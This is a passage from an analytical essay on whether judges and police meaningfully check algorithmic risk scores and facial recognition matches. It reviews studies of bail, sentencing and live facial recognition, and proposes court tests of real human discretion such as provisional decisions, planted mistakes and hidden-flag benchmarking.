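These judges did weigh other material, as the second premise assumes, but doing so made most of them less accurate. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff in the report. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what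 a defendant could afford.

The finding depends on an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which Angelova and colleagues based on similar defendants who, largely by chance, came before more lenient judges. Without that estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98 per cent. The judges also had little chance to learn more about the defendants. They generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. A sentencing judge who has read a long report and heard from both lawyers may make better use of the extra information.

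Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm did worse than the commissioners. Differences between the tools may explain part of this, since the mid-Atlantic city had built its own and updated it with local data, while the PSA uses the same scoring formula everywhere. The studies also made different comparisons, and a tool can rank people well but still recommend bail for too many of them. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which tests how well the tool ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail more often than the commissioners did.

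### Kentucky judges and the cover of a recommendation

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges stop demanding money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found a larger effect than that figure when it examined the type of bail judges set. Judges became about 50 per cent more likely to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Both results can be right, because a defendant given money bail may pay it and go free.

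A change in Kentucky's law helps separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Before the change, judges could learn whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. Afterwards, the software calculated the ratings the same way, but a low or moderate rating came with a recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had used them in about 80 per cent of cases before the change, and adjusted for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation itself made bail without money 30 to 40 per cent more likely for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

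The clearest evidence comes from people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge could see without software that these defendants were low risk, yet their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law began recommending against it.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the legislature had advised release. The data fit this explanation but do not show any judge's motives. If it is right, a recommendation can change an official's decision without changing their view of the defendant. A rule that lets officials disagree would do little about this, because it would not reduce their risk of blame.

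An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also compares about 119,000 cases involving white defendants with about 23,000 involving Black defendants. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law changed, white and Black defendants with low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates.

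Differences in scores explain only part of the racial gap in lenient bail that followed. If judges had applied the recommendation automatically, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the racial difference in response came from variation between judges, with those who saw more Black defendants changing their practice less. Albright could not fully separate this pattern from differences between rural and urban counties.

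A Black defendant in one of those counties might have a good complaint that the judge used discretion to reject a score favouring release. This would be the reverse of Loomis's complaint, which was about the court's use of the score against him.

### Virginia sentences near the cut-off

Most of these studies concern bail, which officials decide quickly and mainly by predicting behaviour. Evidence from Virginia is closer to *Loomis*, because judges there see risk scores at sentencing. In the early 2000s, the state added a risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines to keep more low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative to incarceration for anyone who scored below a cut-off, and the judge could reject that recommendation.

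Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so a sudden difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

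The recommendation was "determinative", in the language of *Loomis*, for at least six in every hundred offenders near the cutoff. They would have received another kind of sentence if their scores had been a point or so different. The judges could no doubt have listed independent reasons in each case, and an appeal court reading one transcript could not have told whether that offender was among the six. Wisconsin's COMPAS does not come with such a formal sentencing recommendation, so its effect there may be smaller. Still, the figures show that a score can decide some sentences even in a system where judges often reject it.

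Virginia judges often rejected the recommendations based on risk scores. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. Judges also tended to be lenient with young offenders despite their high scores. Young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with the 15 points it would have risen if judges had followed every recommendation.

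Leniency toward young defendants is probably the best example of discretion working as courts hope. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score from prison may accept that the prediction is accurate and still think prison unjust. Many such decisions would count as errors by the measure that Angelova and colleagues used for bail, but they are not necessarily errors at sentencing, where judges have aims besides preventing crime.

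Discretion also had drawbacks. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with white offenders than with Black offenders who had the same high score. Overall, the tool did not reduce incarceration, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use it less over time.

### Whether officials rely on scores too much

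*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and prediction tools, concludes that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on the tools. It cites frequent overrides, small effects in Dane County and the declining use of scores in Virginia. The review acknowledges that good studies have covered only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

This is a fair statement about the average judge, but it is less reassuring for any particular defendant. An override rate does not measure how much judges checked, so it cannot rule out automation bias. A judge who approved 30 recommendations unread and rejected ten others because of an out-of-state address would have an override rate of 25 per cent, despite handling both the approvals and the rejections poorly.

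Judges also vary widely around the average. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that when a tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges followed it less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. When judges departed from the tool, it was often because they penalised criminal history or the seriousness of the charge more heavily than it did. Since a tool normally counts criminal history already, some of these judges may have counted it twice.

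Laboratory studies avoid some of the difficulties of courtroom data because researchers can control what people see. *Man and machine* describes one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. But volunteers predicting a stranger's behaviour have no caseload, no election to win and no risk that a newspaper will report their decision. Those pressures are central to Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky, so the 7 per cent figure cannot be applied to judges.

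### How well people check a face match

The third premise is easier to test for face matches, because a researcher can know the right answer. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people candidate lists that software had drawn from a database of passport photographs. Participants had to find the person they were looking for or decide that the person was not on the list. They made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adults.

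Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did about 20 percentage points better. Job experience alone was evidently not enough to improve performance, which matters because police forces often describe their reviewers only as trained or experienced.

Software has improved greatly since 2015, so the right person should now appear at the top of more lists. But better software also finds closer look-alikes, so the reviewer's task has not necessarily become easier. Participants in the experiment had only faces to go on, whereas a detective may be able to find out that a candidate was in prison on the day of the crime, so the experiment does not give an error rate for detectives.

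A reviewer also usually knows what the software has concluded. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the faces in each pair were. Some first saw the pair labeled as the same person or as different people. The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

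Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person made no difference. This raises a concern about systems that rely on two human checks, such as the one in South Wales, because the first officer's opinion may influence the second much as the software influenced the first. Police officers may resist such influence better than volunteers, or worse when a suspect is walking away, but the experiment cannot show which.

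### Checks on London's streets

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments and analysed 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 of the matches not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd, stopped the other 22, and found that the software had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

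The human check reduced the number of innocent people stopped but did not come close to eliminating it. Officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, but nobody checked the identities of the 16 people they let go, so some of those rejections may also have been mistakes. Even if all 16 were correct, officers accepted at least 14 of 30 false alerts, or nearly half.

London has since changed the software behind those figures. According to the judgment in *Thompson and Carlo*, false alerts there had become rare by 2025. Officers apparently still approached most of the people who were falsely flagged.

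Better software also makes the human check harder to assess. In late 2024, London's facial recognition cameras went more than three months without a false alert. During that time, an officer who approved every match without looking would have had the same perfect record as one who compared the photographs carefully. Officers who rarely see a false alert also have good reason to expect the next alert to be correct, which makes a rare mistake easier to miss.

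Detectives who search stored photographs have more time than officers in the street to check a match, but some have failed to check properly. The *Washington Post* investigation of January 2025 examined 23 American police departments that had kept detailed records of their face recognition searches, and found that 15 had arrested matched suspects without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The departments were not a random sample, so the figure does not show how common the practice is nationally. It also does not show how often detectives doubted a candidate and dropped the lead. Detectives may leave no record when they correctly rule out a look-alike, whereas courts record both the bail recommendation and the judge's decision, so researchers can count the recommendations that judges reject.

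## How a court could test whether discretion is exercised

A judge deciding one case could look for several kinds of evidence that the official weighed the case instead of following the tool, but could not run an experiment like those in Wisconsin and Utah. Each kind of evidence reveals a different failure, though officials who know what the court will look for can often evade these checks.

### Reasons that would stand without the output

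The simplest test, which Judge Gordon used in Minnesota, is whether the other grounds would justify the decision without the risk score or facial recognition match. It catches decisions that had no other basis, such as the arrest that Osorio alleges in Kentucky. It misses decisions like that of Judge Baker, who had respectable reasons for prison but chose it because of the score. It is also easy to satisfy, since an official can usually find another reason in a criminal file.

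An official may also cite a score that made no difference to the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Heavy caseloads and public scrutiny were among the pressures on them, and a judge is unlikely to mention either in court.

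A court could learn more if officials had to say what would have changed their minds. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper about delegating work to AI agents, calls such a statement a falsifier. A judge might say that she would have granted probation if the defendant had had stable housing, and an appeal court could then check the file for an address. But the paper acknowledges that a completed form does not establish whether its contents describe how the decision was actually made.

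### A decision recorded before the output appears

An official could record a provisional decision before seeing the score and a final one afterwards. If the software withheld the score until the official saved the provisional decision, a court would have direct evidence of whether the decision changed. If Judge Horne had written down Loomis's sentence before reading the COMPAS pages, the Wisconsin Supreme Court would not have had to rely on his later assurance.

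*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this step, along with written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing, and an audit of some agreements. If decision-makers have to give reasons only when they override the tool, agreeing with it is less work.

According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, experiments have found that people over-rely on AI less often when they must decide before seeing its output, but that they prefer systems without this requirement. An official who resents the extra step could enter "detain" for everyone and fill in the real decision later. A court might notice a hundred identical first entries, but not that an official had learned the score from a colleague before entering a decision.

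The method is harder to use with live facial recognition, because an officer has nothing to judge until the software shows a match. A detective with a candidate list could at least compare the faces before seeing how the software ranked them.

### Time and information

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns human review of AI-generated software, suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time a competent reviewer needs. If a file takes ten minutes to read and an official closes it after 40 seconds, the official has not read it properly. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the official did read it, because an official can leave a file open while doing something else.

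The official also needs to know what produced the score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* discusses research by Stevenson and Slobogin on youth, which raises many risk scores. A judge who doesn't know this could shorten a sentence because the defendant is 19, then lengthen it because of a score that is high mainly because of the defendant's age. A court could check whether the report explained the role of age. An agency could pass that check with a paragraph of standard wording, so the court should also look for signs that the judge understood how age affected the score.

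### Override rates and planted mistakes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its work. This test can detect complete rubber-stamping if the person has seen enough cases for a mistake to be likely. But a manager who wants a respectable override rate can tell staff to reject one recommendation in ten, and the staff can choose cases where little is at stake. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases as well.

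An agency could also plant mistakes and count how many its reviewers catch. This would suit London's cameras, where false alerts are now rare. The planted faces would have to resemble people on the watchlist as closely as real false matches do, or officers would soon learn to spot the tests. Planted mistakes are less useful for risk scores because nobody knows the right score for a particular person, but an agency could still add someone else's conviction to a test file and see whether the reviewer notices.

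### Comparison with officials who do not see the output

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose prospective benchmarking, in which agencies set aside a random sample of cases for officials to decide without the tool. Courts and the public could use the sample to check the tool and see how much it influences officials.

Suppose an agency randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. Its tool flags 400 people in each group as high risk, but only the officials handling the second group see the flags.

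| Officials' decisions | Flags hidden | Flags shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, out of 400 flagged people | 240 | 340 |
| Detained, out of 600 unflagged people | 60 | 30 |
| Agreed with the tool | 780 | 910 |
| Differed from the tool | 220 | 90 |

An official agrees with the tool by detaining a flagged person or releasing an unflagged one. Officials do this 240 + 540 = 780 times when they don't see the flags and 340 + 570 = 910 times when they do.

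If the agency had never hidden the flags, a court would see only the last column. The 9 per cent override rate would show that officials could depart from the tool and sometimes did. But seeing the flags led officials to detain 100 more flagged people and 30 fewer unflagged people. Since the groups are comparable, the flags changed at least 130 decisions. The number could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the flags led officials to detain 110 flagged people they would otherwise have released, and to release ten they would otherwise have detained, the table would still show a difference of 100.

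The agreement rate cannot show this influence. Suppose officials at a second agency agree with the tool in 910 of 1,000 cases whether or not they see its flags. Both agencies would report 91 per cent agreement and 9 per cent overrides, but the second agency's overall results would have been the same without the tool. A court can distinguish deference from independent agreement only through a test that hides the flags from officials, as researchers did with bail scores.

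Hiding the flags from some officials would still not show whether a flag had changed the outcome for any particular detained person. Of the 340 flagged people detained in the second group, at least 100 would have gone free if officials had not seen the flags. The number cannot exceed about 160, because that is how many flagged people were released by the first group of officials, who did not see the flags. The chance that the flag made the difference is therefore between 29 and 47 per cent for each of the 340. On these figures alone, none of them could prove on the balance of probabilities that the flag led to their detention.

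The comparison measures how much the tool influences officials, but not whether that influence leads to wrong decisions. If the tool predicts well, some of the extra detentions may have been justified. An agency could also distort the result by sending its easiest cases to the group without flags, so someone independent should control the random assignment. Officials who have used a tool for years may have learned to judge cases by the same patterns, in which case the comparison would understate the tool's influence even with the flags hidden.

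### The case for following the tool more often

These tests assume that an official's own judgement is worth protecting. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, argues that it often is not before trial. He would normally require judges to follow a tool validated with local data and regularly re-evaluated. Courts would detain only people it rates as high risk, unless extremely persuasive evidence, such as a threat to kill someone, showed otherwise.

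Slobogin's main reason is that judges use their discretion to detain too many people. He cites preliminary figures from San Francisco, where the Public Safety Assessment recommended detaining 17 per cent of Black arrestees and 24 per cent of white arrestees. Judges detained 65 per cent of Black arrestees and 58 per cent of white arrestees. The figures do not account for other things the judges knew, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that discretion mainly protects defendants from harsh software.

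Discretion can also produce unequal treatment. *Judging Risk* found extremely wide variation between judges, and between judicial circuits, in how they used Virginia's sentencing tool. Two offenders with the same score could get different sentences depending on the judge or circuit. Slobogin adds that a bail judge's reasons are opaque and almost never written down, whereas a tool's factors can be inspected.

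The most serious objection is that even a validated tool makes many mistakes. Slobogin himself cites a New Mexico study with a false positive rate of 71 per cent even if courts detained only people with the highest score, which suggests that they would hold most of those people unnecessarily. In the bail data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, both the risk score and a large language model did worse than the judge. Slobogin's proposal is also much easier to defend for bail than for sentencing, because a sentencing judge has to decide what punishment someone deserves as well as what they might do next. Pruss (2021) argues that risk tools neglect the interpretation involved in judging.

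In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) questions whether people should have a general right to a human decision-maker. He finds that neither accuracy nor the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons justifies one, partly because human decisions can be flawed and opaque too. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He would guard against automation bias with measures such as frequent audits, because individual complaints are an erratic safeguard.

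Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that machines give more weight to whatever can be counted, which can change the nature of the decision rather than just making it less biased. Huq accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, but includes the predictive part of sentencing among the tasks they might do. That part is hard to separate from the rest of the sentencing decision when a judge gives a single number of years.

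Good average performance also does little for someone whose file is wrong. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because of an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

### What the official is there to do

Catching a mistake like Taylor's is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind, including correcting errors, explaining the decision, treating the people affected with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the system down. Unless lawmakers specify the role, nobody can tell whether the person is performing it.

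Planting mistakes would show whether a police officer corrects false matches, but not whether a judge explains a sentence well. If the aim is to slow the police down, the number of searches may matter more than the accuracy of each review.

Crootof and colleagues also describe a case in which human review improved a bad system without making it acceptable. Michigan used software to identify unemployment insurance fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations the software made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person reviewed.

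The roles in Crootof and colleagues' approach can conflict. For example, an officer who slows the system down may also delay the correction of a mistake. An agency could also choose an easy role for its reviewer after being sued, claiming that the reviewer was there to explain decisions when the public had expected the reviewer to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that vague goals may make it nearly impossible to verify whether the human achieves them.

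*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes apparent from actual human involvement. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who listens to a complaint but has no power to bend the rules. The clerk's presence encourages people to argue their case to someone who cannot help them. It can also prevent the public from recognising that the process is automated and debating whether it should be.

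Their distinction between real and apparent involvement explains what is wrong with a ceremonial reviewer, but they concede that involvement is a matter of degree. The officials in the example of the 2,000 people are not ceremonial, since they reject the tool's advice 90 times, yet its flags still change many of their decisions. A court would have to decide how much influence is too much, and the distinction sets no threshold.

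*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official. A judge might weigh a score carefully even though the defendant cannot understand or question it. Evidence that the official exercised discretion would not address that problem.

### Making the agency prove that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that most research contradicts their assumptions. He thinks governments have relied on human oversight without checking that people can provide it. He fears that a promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe and lets its owners blame front-line staff when it fails. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind a face recognition system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed the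 investigation, although police leaders had chosen to adopt the system.

Green would require an agency to justify both the tool and the oversight before using either. The agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and is trustworthy, then test whether people make better decisions with it, first in experiments with volunteers and then with the officials who would use it. It would publish the evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adopting the tool, the agency would monitor how officials use it, including whether their overrides differ by race.

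Not all the evidence goes against human oversight. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which hundreds of American child protection workers used an algorithm in real cases, and concludes that human oversight can make decisions more efficient and fairer. This weakens the claim that oversight always fails, but it is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. A more practical objection is that testing takes time, and officials keep making their own mistakes without the tool in the meantime. An elected body might also approve a popular but unfair system.

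Green's proposal is for legislators, but courts could adopt part of it through the burden of proof. A challenger would first show that an official had seen the tool's output. If the agency then relied on human review to defend the decision, it would have to produce evidence that the review worked. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach in the Uber case. The rule makes sense because the agency controls the records and can hide the output from reviewers in a sample of cases, while none of the 340 detained people in the example could prove what had happened in their own case.

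The rule would be harder to apply to sentencing. The prosecution defends the sentence on appeal, but it does not control how judges receive scores and cannot order them to take part in an experiment. The court system or the corrections department would have to collect the evidence. Until one of them did, an appeal court could refuse to accept a judge's later assurance that a score had made no difference, and order a new hearing before a judge who had not seen the score.
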